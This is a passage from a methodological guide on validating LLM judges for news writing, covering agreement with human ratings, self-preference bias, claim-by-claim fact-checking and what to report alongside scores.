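Good results on SummEval also do not guarantee good results elsewhere. Phi-4 had the highest average correlation on SummEval, at 0.52, but only 0.21 on the conversations in MT-Bench. Phi-4-Reasoning rose from 0.48 on SummEval to 0.57 on MT-Bench. Two larger models, rather than people, provided the MT-Bench reference scores, so these changes may reflect a different standard as well as a different task.

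### Information that the stated score leaves out

A low correlation does not show whether the judge failed to detect a text's quality or detected it but gave a rating that did not reflect it. To find out, Haldar and colleagues recorded the judges' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text, just before each judge gave its rating. They then used a sparse autoencoder to split these activations into separate features, most of which are inactive for any given text.

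For each criterion, the researchers picked the few dozen features that were active more often for either the summaries the experts rated well or the ones they rated badly. They used these features to train a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the experts' ratings. They trained it on 1,280 summaries and used it to make predictions for the other 320.

| Alpha with the experts on 320 summaries | Gemma 3, stated score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, stated score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
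|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Faithfulness | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | −0.42 | 0.56 | −0.11 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The probe did better in seven of eight cases, although the advantage for relevance was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison favored the probe because it had been trained on expert ratings and the judge had not. The researchers therefore also trained a correction that used only the probabilities the judge gave to the five possible ratings. This raised alpha for fluency to 0.38 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. Much of the fluency problem therefore came from how the judges used the scale, but the activations still held information that the ratings did not.

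The probe does not show that the judge uses these features when scoring. The training and test summaries also shared articles and summarization systems, which may have made the predictions easier. Most newsrooms could not use the method because it requires access to the model's internals.

Evaluators could use a simpler correction, fitted to human ratings, that converts the judge's scores to the human scale. Applying it automatically is risky. A conversion that preserved the order of the scores raised alpha for fluency to 0.29 for both judges but lowered it in five of the six other cases. For Qwen's relevance scores, alpha fell from 0.52 to 0.30. Evaluators should keep such a correction only if it improves agreement on texts that weren't used to fit it.

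### Leading models as judges

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested much larger judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all among the leading models in spring 2026. Each judge saw a source with six anonymous summaries, one by a person and five by models, and scored each summary from 1 to 5. To compare each judge's ranking with that of the selected crowd workers, the researchers calculated Kendall's tau and counted how often the judge and most of the workers preferred the same summary in a pair.

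| Judge | Faithfulness: tau, same preference | Coherence: tau, same preference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70, 82.5% | 0.72, 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.74, 81.7% | 0.70, 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.72, 73.4% | 0.78, 75.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 0.73, 77.5% | 0.74, 72.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.66, 76.8% | 0.73, 71.5% |

These taus are far higher than the 0.25 to 0.44 that Haldar and colleagues found for smaller judges on SummEval, but the studies differ in more than judge size. The larger judges could compare six summaries directly. The sources also included Chinese novels, European laws and recorded scientific talks, and the published agreement figures combine these with the news. The workers did not rate fluency, so the study cannot show whether leading models are better at scoring fluency.

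The two statistics are also hard to reconcile. GPT-5.4 matches people's coherence preferences on 78.3% of pairs, which without ties would give a tau of 2 × 0.783 − 1, or 0.57, but its reported tau is 0.72. Different ways of combining the workers' ratings and handling ties may explain the gap. Gemini is the best judge of coherence by tau, while GPT-5.4 is best by shared preferences. An evaluator choosing between them should therefore not rely on tau, which suggests closer agreement with people. By shared preferences, even the best judge of coherence disagreed with people on more than one pair in five.

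### Whole articles and unfinished stories

A judge has more to assess in a full news article than in a summary. In *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced NewsAgent, a test in which models search for background, choose what to include and write an article. To check their judge, they took 100 articles by BBC and Associated Press journalists and had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each write about the same events. This gave three articles per event and 300 pairs in all.

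Two people read each pair without knowing who or what had written the articles. They agreed on a winner in 283 pairs, so people may find it much easier to agree on the better of two articles than on separate scores from 1 to 5.

The judge compared the same 283 pairs using two different prompts. Under the first, it had to choose the better article and briefly explain why. Under the second, it had to choose a winner on each of factual consistency, logical consistency, importance, readability, objectivity and journalistic style before choosing an overall winner.

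| Judge | Agreement with people, overall question only | Agreement with people, six qualities first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 69% |

With the first prompt, GPT-4 was hardly better than guessing. Both judges did better with the second prompt, which had them compare the articles quality by quality. That prompt also made them write six short comparisons before the overall verdict, while the first asked for the winner before the reason. This order may explain part of the gain, since Chiang and Lee also got better scores when a judge wrote its analysis first.

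The 72% applies only to the overall verdict. The annotators did not choose a winner for each quality, so the study cannot show whether GPT-4 judged readability or objectivity well. GPT-4's verdicts on factual consistency should be treated with particular caution, because the prompt contained the two articles but no source.

In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) validated separate criteria. They removed one to three sentences from news articles, encyclopedia entries and short stories, and had 20 models fill the gaps. GPT-4.1-mini scored the results from 1 to 5, and two experienced annotators scored 300 of them with the same rubric.

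| Criterion | Annotators with each other (Cohen's kappa) | Judge with first and second annotator (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence with the text on both sides | 0.72 | 0.59, 0.55 |
| Faithfulness to the surrounding text | 0.70 | 0.55, 0.54 |
| Fluency | 0.70 | 0.64, 0.58 |
| Narrative consistency | 0.49 | 0.65, 0.57 |
| Informativeness | 0.66 | 0.58, 0.58 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable because its agreement with people is close to people's agreement with each other. The table does not support that comparison because it reports Spearman correlation for the judge and kappa for the two annotators, and the same pair of raters can have quite different values on the two measures. Comparing them anyway would make the judge seem to agree with people on narrative consistency better than they agree with each other. A Spearman correlation between the two annotators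 would have allowed a proper comparison.

The judge's correlations can still be compared with one another. The correlation for fluency is among the highest here, although it was usually the lowest on SummEval. The poor SummEval results may be due as much to that dataset as to a general inability to judge fluency. However, only about 30% of the full collection comes from news, and the agreement figures are not given separately for news.

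### Preference for machine-written text

The 2023 G-Eval paper found that its GPT-4 judge gave GPT-3.5's news summaries higher average scores than summaries by professional freelance writers, even when human raters preferred the freelancers' work. The raters barely agreed with one another, with an alpha of 0.07, so their preferences are a weak standard. But random disagreement does not explain why the judge consistently favoured the machine's summaries.

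By contrast, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found that crowd workers ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset. LLM judges ranked the human summary higher in 70% to 95% of cases, excluding each model's verdicts on its own summaries. LLM judges therefore need not have a general preference for machine-written text. However, people rated GPT-5.4 and Claude higher than the human writers for coherence, so a judge that prefers a model's text on this criterion may simply be agreeing with readers.

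On whole articles, the evidence is less clear. In the NewsAgent study, GPT-4 did not rank journalists' articles highest, and it particularly favored the journalistic style of Qwen3-32B. Chien and colleagues give an example of this model's writing, a report on the footballer Kirsty Maclean's move to Liverpool. The BBC states that she has 10 Scotland caps and lists her trophies. Qwen gives her "multiple caps" and adds that her "technical flair" should strengthen the midfield. A judge could take that sentence for useful context, though an editor might cut it. Chien and colleagues do not separately report the judge's agreement with people on pairs that include a journalist's article, so the preference could be either a bias or a fair verdict.

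A strict criterion can also favour models. One dataset in the study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues consists of news articles about scientific papers. When an automatic method checked each claim against the paper alone, the human-written articles scored 0.052 below the models' average on a scale from 0 to 1. But on a sample of 24 papers, human raters scored the human-written articles 0.37 points higher for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Journalists explain technical terms with knowledge from outside the paper, and the automatic method counted these explanations as unsupported. The raters apparently did not mind them.

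### A judge's preference for its own text

Models also tend to favour their own writing. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues first averaged the scores from four judges, leaving out the model that wrote the summary, and then included that model's own score.

| Human lead over the model's summaries, in points | Without the model's own verdict | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, coherence | 0.02 | −0.13 |
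| Gemini 3.1 Pro, coherence | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, faithfulness | 0.49 | 0.26 |

These differences look small only because each model contributes one of the five verdicts being averaged. GPT-5.4's verdict on the coherence of its own summaries had to be about 0.75 points more favourable than the other judges' average to move the overall average by 0.15 points. For Claude's verdict on the faithfulness of its own summaries, the gap was 1.15 points. Across all five models, the average gap is about 0.7 points for faithfulness and 0.4 for coherence.

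The paper highlights coherence and conciseness because the model overtook the human writers only on those two criteria. The effect was larger for faithfulness, but it changed no ranking there because the human writers' lead was also larger. An evaluator who uses one model both to write reports and to check them against their sources has more reason to worry about the effect on faithfulness than on coherence.

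Some of the difference may be general leniency, which would raise the scores of every text the judge reads. Spiliopoulou and colleagues separate the two with a regression, which in simplified form is

judge's score = a + b × human score + c.

Here a and b describe how the judge uses the scale, and c applies only if the judge wrote the text. In their illustration, a is 0, b is 0.8 and c is 0.25. A text that people score at 0.5 gets 0.40 from the judge if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it. The judge's own texts may deserve high scores on average, and the human scores account for that.

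Measured this way, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own texts and those of other models from the same developer. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own texts. These models are old, so the results do not show which current judges are biased. The method also depends on good human scores. If raters miss a real difference in quality between a judge's own texts and others, a judge that scores the difference correctly will look biased.

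The simplest precaution is to use a judge and a writing model from different developers. If several models write the reports, the evaluator can average several judges' scores for each report, leaving out any judge from the same developer as the model that wrote it.

### Poor texts that pass

When most reports are good, a judge can agree with people on nearly all of them and still miss most of the bad ones. In this invented example, people and a judge have scored 200 reports, and the newsroom publishes any report that scores 4 or more.

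| | Judge gives 4 or 5 | Judge gives 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People give 4 or 5 | 176 | 4 |
| People give 1 to 3 | 12 | 8 |

The judge agrees with the human raters on 184 of the 200 reports, or 92%. Passing every report would give 90% agreement, because only 20 of them are poor. The judge passes 12 of those 20.

Laddha and colleagues counted how often LLM judges agreed with people on whether a SummEval summary deserved at least a 4. Qwen2.5-1.5B agreed 69.0% of the time and Qwen3-14B 68.7%, but their average Spearman correlations with human ratings were 0.15 and 0.49. The two models look equally good by agreement rate, although the smaller one barely distinguishes better summaries from worse ones.

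A judge can also be too harsh on one criterion or set of texts and too lenient on another. Gemma and Qwen scored fluency too harshly on SummEval, while most of the judges that Donati and colleagues tested on Italian summaries were too lenient. For each criterion, the evaluator therefore has to count the poor texts a judge accepts separately from the good texts it rejects.

Having several judges discuss a text may not catch more errors. Laddha and colleagues tested this by having judges mark answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions as correct or incorrect. In each debate, three judges gave separate verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning for up to five rounds. The best debate, among three copies of Qwen3-4B, was 87.0% accurate, compared with 87.8% for the same model alone. In 35% to 40% of the cases where the copies first disagreed, one that had been right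 changed its verdict to match the others.

A vote among three of the strongest judges, without discussion, reached 89.6%, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge, because the three judges mostly made the same mistakes. Scores from 1 to 5 for news reports might behave differently, since averaging can preserve disagreement that is lost in a verdict. If an evaluator uses several judges, these results still favour collecting their scores independently.

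### Why SummEval results may not carry over

A judge that is good at detecting surface errors in SummEval's old summaries may be poor at detecting misleading emphasis or missing attribution, which are more likely in current reports.

Correlation also tends to fall when texts become more alike in quality, even if the judge is exactly as accurate as before. Suppose a judge's scores equal the human scores plus random errors with a standard deviation of e, and the human scores have a standard deviation of s. The Pearson correlation between them is

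r = s / √(s² + e²).

Suppose a judge's scores equal the human ratings plus random error with a standard deviation of 0.6. On a varied set of texts, where the human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings is 0.86. If nearly all the texts are good and the ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.4, the same judge's correlation falls to 0.55.

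In *Beyond N-Grams*, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) collected human scores for summaries of news in eight languages by GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The scores from the first round were so close together that the researchers deliberately damaged a third of the summaries. To lower coherence, for example, they reordered sentences and replaced nouns and verbs with their dictionary forms. This restored the spread but also made the judge's task easier, so a high correlation on such a set may only show that the judge can recognise broken text.

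Longer sources reveal other weaknesses. For the articles about scientific papers, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues found that models scored 0.03 points higher than people for coherence when the paper was among the shortest third, but 0.13 points lower when it was among the longest third. SummEval consists of short summaries of single news stories, so it offers little evidence on how a judge handles such weaknesses.

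The SummEval ratings have been public for years, so a newer judge may have been trained on them. Good results on SummEval are a reason to try a judge, but the newsroom can only tell whether to trust it on its own texts by comparing the judge's scores with human ratings of those texts.

### A validation procedure

The evaluator should start with a random sample of the texts the judge will score, including every type of source and every writing model in use. This sample may contain very few poor texts. In the invented example, the judge passed 60% of the 20 poor reports, but with so few of them the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The evaluator should therefore add a second batch of texts that are likely to be poor, found through editors' corrections, reader complaints or a weaker writing model. Choosing this batch by the judge's own low scores would leave out the poor texts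 that the judge passes. The evaluator should report results for the two batches separately, because poor texts are more common in the second batch than in the texts the judge will normally score.

The sample should be larger than most evaluators would expect. This table shows the approximate 95% confidence interval for a Spearman correlation of 0.5.

| Texts | Interval |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 to 0.69 |
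| 100 | 0.33 to 0.64 |
| 400 | 0.42 to 0.57 |

With 50 texts, the evaluator could not tell a useful judge from a weak one. Mondshine and colleagues estimate that reliable results need about 400 texts per language. Hossain and colleagues' annotators spent an average of eight minutes on each text. At that speed, three raters would need 160 hours in total to each rate 400 texts. A newsroom that can rate only 100 texts can still detect a very poor judge, but it should publish the wide uncertainty interval with the result.

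At least three people should rate every text, using the same rubric and material as the judge. If the judge scores coherence without seeing the source, the raters should too. They can practise on about 20 examples and discuss them, but should then rate alone, without knowing who or what wrote each text. It is also worth repeating some texts to check whether each rater is consistent, as Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues did with 5% of theirs. If the evaluator removes unreliable raters, the report should give the agreement both before and after, since removing people who disagree raises the agreement among the rest.

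Before adjusting the judge's prompt, the evaluator should set aside at least half of the rated texts and not use them until the prompt is final. All texts about the same event should go in the same group, so that the prompt cannot be fitted to a story that also appears in the test. The scores from Kochelka and colleagues' DeepSeek judge agreed with human ratings much less on new texts than on the texts used to refine its prompt.

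The evaluator then calculates the results for each criterion separately:

- the rank correlation, at the level that fits the job
- alpha or weighted kappa, and the average difference between the judge's scores and people's
- the share of poor texts the judge passes and the share of good ones it rejects

The evaluator should report agreement for each criterion separately, because an average over all the criteria would hide a failure like the one on fluency. The evaluator should also break down the results by type of source and by writer, because good overall agreement can hide a bias against reports from false sources or in favour of the judge's own text.

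Agreement among the human raters is the benchmark for the judge, so both should be measured with the same statistics. With three raters, the evaluator compares the first with the average of the other two, then compares the judge with that same average. Repeating this for the second and third raters and averaging each set of results gives comparable figures for the judge and the raters. If the judge agrees with the raters as well as they agree with each other, more prompt changes are unlikely to produce a measurable improvement. If the raters barely agree with each other, the rubric probably needs to be revised first.

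A bootstrap gives a confidence interval for any of these statistics. A program draws stories at random from the test set, putting each one back, until it has as many as the original set. It calculates the statistic on this new set and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two judges, the program should calculate the difference between them on each new set, as Haldar and colleagues did for their probes, because both judges are then evaluated on the same easy and difficult texts.

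The evaluator should decide what counts as good enough before seeing the results. For coherence scores used to compare two writing systems, the standard might be a correlation with human ratings whose interval lies entirely above 0.4. For scores used to decide whether to publish a report, a limit on the share of poor texts that pass matters more.

The evaluator has to check the judge again after any change to its model, version, prompt, scale or reasoning effort. This takes little work, because the evaluator can run the new judge on the texts people have already rated. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so it is sensible to rescore a small fixed set every month as well. The evaluator needs new human ratings when the newsroom changes its writing model or starts covering a different kind of story, or after using the old test set to choose between so many prompts that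 the set no longer counts as unseen.

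## Checking factual accuracy separately and reporting it beside the scores

Scores for coherence, fluency and faithfulness can agree closely with human ratings without showing whether the reports are true. To find out, someone has to compare the claims in each report with evidence other than the source.

### From a report to a list of checked claims

A person or model checks factual accuracy claim by claim, as for faithfulness, but against outside evidence instead of the source. The checker leaves out opinions and vague praise. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "it reopened on Tuesday" needs the bridge's name and the date. The third label is "impossible to check" instead of "not mentioned", and the evaluator reports the share of claims under each label.

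The model's short report on the Tolbury bridge contained six claims, and the newspaper article supported three of them. The last column shows what a checker might find in the council's records.

| Claim | Against the article | Against the council's records |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge dates from 1931. | Not mentioned | Supported |
| The bridge reopened on Tuesday. | Supported | Supported |
| The repairs cost £4 million. | Supported | Contradicted (£6 million) |
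| Divers found cracks in a pier. | Supported | Supported |
| They found the cracks in March. | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The work will keep the bridge safe for 30 years. | Not mentioned as a fact | Impossible to check |

The faithfulness and factual accuracy scores are both three out of six, but they count different sets of claims. The model copied the newspaper's mistake about the cost, which is faithful but inaccurate, and added a building date that is correct but not in the newspaper.

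The evidence has to be independent of the source. A web search for the repair cost would probably bring up the newspaper's own article and a few sites that copied it. If the checker counts those as support, it measures faithfulness to the source again instead of factual accuracy.

Claims about a developing story also need to be checked against a fixed date, because a death toll that is right on Monday can be far too low by Thursday. The evaluator has to decide whether to compare a report with what officials knew when it appeared or with what turned out to be true, and apply the same rule to every report.

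### How FActScore does the calculation

The best-known version of this calculation comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Freelancers split each biography into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. For a single text y, the score is

f(y) = supported facts in y / all facts in y.

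A system's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the texts it did not refuse to write. The systems are long outdated, but their results show what the formula counts. All figures are percentages.

| System | FActScore | Supported | Not supported | Irrelevant | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 42.3 | 43.2 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 50.0 | 27.5 | 8.3 | 14.2 |
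| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 64.9 | 11.1 | 14.8 | 9.3 |

ChatGPT's score is 50.0 / (100 − 14.2), or 58.3%, because irrelevant facts count against a system and refusals are excluded. The score doesn't measure how much a text tells the reader, so a report with three safe facts gets 100%, while a full account with 28 correct facts and two errors gets 93%.

Min and colleagues assume that nobody could dispute whether the evidence supports a fact, that all facts matter equally and that the evidence does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions roughly hold there, but the assumptions hold less well for news. In the first hours after an earthquake, two agencies may give different death tolls, and a wrong death toll matters more than a misspelt street name.

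"Not supported" also covers both claims that the source contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts, they attributed 23% to what the whole Wikipedia page said or left out. In one case, neither the page on the actress Julia Faye nor the page on the film *Cleopatra* mentioned the other. Treating an omission as an error is reasonable for a film credit but not for a claim about a council meeting that only one reporter attended, so news needs a separate label for claims that nobody could check.

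Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which estimated a system's overall score with an error of less than 2%. It may have mislabelled more than 2% of the individual facts, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

### When a model checks the news

In *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, Yao, Sun and Xue (2025) had GPT-4o and the Chinese model GLM write 92 news stories from prompts that contained errors, such as the basketball player Kobe Bryant returning to the Lakers after his death, or a tennis final on the wrong day. They extracted 1,337 claims from the stories by hand, asked the models whether each was true, and checked the answers themselves.

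For the 697 claims in GPT-4o's own stories, they also searched Google for each claim and gave GPT-4o up to five results. The table shows GPT-4o's verdicts as percentages, first without search and then with it.

| GPT-4o's verdict | All 697 claims | 165 true claims | 532 false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 49 → 69 | 87 → 67 | 38 → 70 |
| Right, but for a wrong reason | 0.7 → 1.6 | 0 → 0.6 | 0.9 → 1.9 |
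| Wrong | 4.7 → 13 | 2.4 → 15 | 5.5 → 13 |
| No verdict | 45 → 16 | 11 → 18 | 56 → 16 |

Search let GPT-4o reach a verdict on far more claims, but nearly all the benefit came from false claims, and it did worse on true ones. Yao and colleagues conclude that models verify true claims better than false ones, but that advantage disappeared with search. GPT-4o's verdicts also became less reliable, with 91% correct without search and 84% with it.

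Three quarters of these claims were false, which would be extraordinarily high for a working news system. Suppose a newsroom's reports contain 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true, and GPT-4o with search makes mistakes at the same rates. It would flag about 72 of the 100 false claims as false, along with about 131 of the true ones. Nearly two thirds of the flagged claims would be true, so a person would have to check each one before counting it as an error.

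Yao and colleagues traced 55 of the 92 wrong verdicts to irrelevant search results, 27 to bad reasoning and 10 to searches that found nothing. In one case of bad reasoning, GPT-4o first rejected the claim that Aryna Sabalenka was the second seed at the 2024 Australian Open. It then worked out from her world ranking that she was, and called the claim accurate.

Searches found nothing for 114 claims, yet GPT-4o still gave a verdict on 74 of them. Most of these guesses were right, probably because most of the claims were false. An evaluator can prevent such guesses by having a program label a claim "impossible to check" whenever the search finds nothing.

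Local news was much harder to check than national news. Without search, GPT-4o gave a wrong verdict, a wrong reason or no verdict for 80% of the claims in its local stories, compared with 39% in its national ones. When asked about a rave in Watertown, Massachusetts, it suggested checking local event listings. Search is of limited use for stories that only a small paper would cover or events from an hour ago. If a report describes a volcanic eruption in Massachusetts this morning, an empty search may only mean that nobody has written about it yet, so someone has to check by phone.

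Current systems search much better. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News stories in six languages during February 2026. Four of the six answered more than 90% correctly. The best systems' accuracy fell by 11% to 13% when they had to answer without options. Failures to find the right page caused over 70% of errors. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, where they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

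When Suzgun and colleagues slightly changed a fact in the question, accuracy fell from between 88% and 96% to between 19% and 70%. The most easily misled model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. A checker asked to verify a claim is in a similar position. It may be safer to first ask the model a neutral question, such as how much the Tolbury repairs cost, and then compare its answer with the claim.

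### Records with gaps

Newsrooms also keep records that could help a checker, such as a log of corrections or a database of past fact-checks. These are rarely complete, and a judge may treat a claim as accurate because the records have no entry for it.

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied this with internet standards, numbered documents that newer ones sometimes replace. Judges reviewed answers that cited one document as the current standard. They could see the title, date and summary of both the old document and the new one. For 24 outdated citations, the researchers deleted the replacement from an official-looking record, which then listed the old document as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 each judge caught.

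| Judge | Both documents, no record | Both documents and the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The record made every judge worse, although the evidence against it was still in the prompt. Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete, or calling it an unverified note, brought back most of the lost catches for the first three judges, along with some false alarms. For Gemma, it brought back at most 5 of the 13 lost catches.

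When the record was correct, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, but a program that just looks up the document would do that too. It is therefore sensible to have a program search the corrections log and a judge read the evidence without seeing the log, and to send a claim to a person if either finds a problem. A judge that sees the log might pass the £4 million repair cost because the log has no correction for it, even with the council's accounts in the prompt. An evaluator would still need to test this arrangement on news, since the experiment covered only technical standards.

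### Audits of AI answers about the news

The largest check by journalists is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with 22 public broadcasters, including the BBC, in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers on several criteria, choosing from "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" and "don't know".

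People usually quote the finding that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, but only 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. Significant sourcing problems, such as a link that did not support the claim, affected 31%. Gemini did worst overall, at 76%, mainly because 72% of its answers had significant sourcing problems. Answers about stories that were still changing had significant issues more often than answers about settled facts. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

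Those assistants are now well over a year old, but a more recent audit by the company Forum AI covers newer chatbots. It found an even larger gap between the combined failure rate and the rate of factual errors. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions. Of the answers about elections, 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% contained a factual error. Across all topics, about 30% of answers contained a factual error, according to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*.

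Forum AI used LLM judges for its scoring, after adjusting them until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. If the judges were mostly stricter or mostly more lenient than the experts in the other 14% of cases, a 30% error rate could shift substantially.

The choice of questions also affects the results. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots, asked about ten false claims in January, repeated them more than 28% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) used 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives and reached a much more favourable verdict. All these audits test answers to questions, many of them chosen to be difficult, so their percentages are not error rates for news articles that a model writes from a source.

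### Fluency and facts as separate scores

In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop models from copying copyrighted books. They scored writing quality and factual accuracy separately to see how much preventing copying reduced each.

For fluency, GPT-4.1-mini scored continuations of novels from 1 to 5. The rubric covered only "local writing quality" and included an instruction to ignore any suspicion that the text came from an existing book. The researchers added this instruction because weaker judges tended to rate copied passages as more fluent. To check facts, they used a version of FActScore on biographies of 183 people. GPT-4.1-mini extracted the claims and compared each with five Google results.

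| Writer | Fluency | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Comma 7B, a model trained only on openly licensed text | 4.10 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 70B with RCAD, an earlier method against copying | 3.46 | 46% |
| The two models combined by Anchored Decoding | 4.23 | 52% |

Comma 7B wrote more fluently than Llama with RCAD, but the share of its claims supported by the search results was only about a third as large. A reader who saw only the fluency scores would choose the wrong model for writing biographies. The fluency scores come from novels and the accuracy scores from biographies, so the table cannot show that any single text was both fluent and false. An evaluator of news should measure fluency and accuracy on the same reports.

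### Two systems with the same average

Suppose systems A and B each write a report from the same 100 articles. An LLM judge scores the writing and the faithfulness, and people check the claims, using a model to help find evidence. All the figures in this example are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Fluency | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Faithfulness | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Claims in 100 reports | 1,200 | 1,000 |
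| Supported | 960 (80%) | 900 (90%) |
| Contradicted | 96 (8%) | 20 (2%) |
| Impossible to check | 144 (12%) | 80 (8%) |
| Reports with a contradicted claim | 52 | 15 |

To get a single number, the evaluator might convert the supported share to the 1 to 5 scale, so that 80% becomes 1 + 4 × 0.80 = 4.2 and 90% becomes 4.6. The averages are then

- System A: (4.6 + 4.8 + 4.3 + 4.2) / 4 = 4.475
- System B: (4.2 + 4.5 + 4.6 + 4.6) / 4 = 4.475.

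A manager who sees only these averages would probably choose the cheaper system. Yet more than half of A's reports contain a claim that the evidence contradicts, compared with about one in seven of B's. This difference is too large to be due to chance. If both systems made a false claim on ten articles, only A did on 42, and only B did on five, the gap is 37 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26 to 48.

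The evaluator should keep the unchecked claims in the total. Dropping them raises the supported shares to 91% and 98%, and a system could then improve its result by filling its reports with details that nobody can verify. Keeping them shows that between 80% and 92% of A's claims are true, and between 90% and 98% of B's. The ranges overlap slightly, but A could match B only if nearly all of A's unchecked claims were true and nearly all of B's were false.

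Besides its advantage in style, A includes slightly more supported claims per report, with an average of 9.6 compared with 9.0 for B. An editor who checks every report before it appears might reasonably prefer A. A site that publishes automatically should not use A, and even B may be unsuitable because 15 in 100 of its reports are faulty.

### What to publish with the scores

Someone outside the newsroom can only judge such a table, or repeat the evaluation, if the evaluator publishes these details:

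- the judge's name and exact version, the dates of the run, the temperature, the reasoning effort and how many ratings went into each score
- the full prompt for every criterion, including the scale and any evaluation steps
- what the judge saw besides the report: the whole source, part of it or nothing
- the exclusion clauses word for word, how far factual errors still moved the coherence and fluency scores, and any texts the evaluator left out
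- agreement with human raters on each criterion, the number of texts and raters, and how well the raters agreed with one another
- whether anyone checked the facts and, if so, who or what did it, against which evidence and on what date, with the shares of claims supported, contradicted and impossible to check

An evaluator may be unable to control some settings. Shah and colleagues report that they reached three of their four judges through a service that set the temperature itself and did not reveal it. An evaluator in that position should list the setting as unknown.

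If nobody checked the facts, the table of scores, not just the methods section, should include a note such as "These scores do not measure whether the reports are true."
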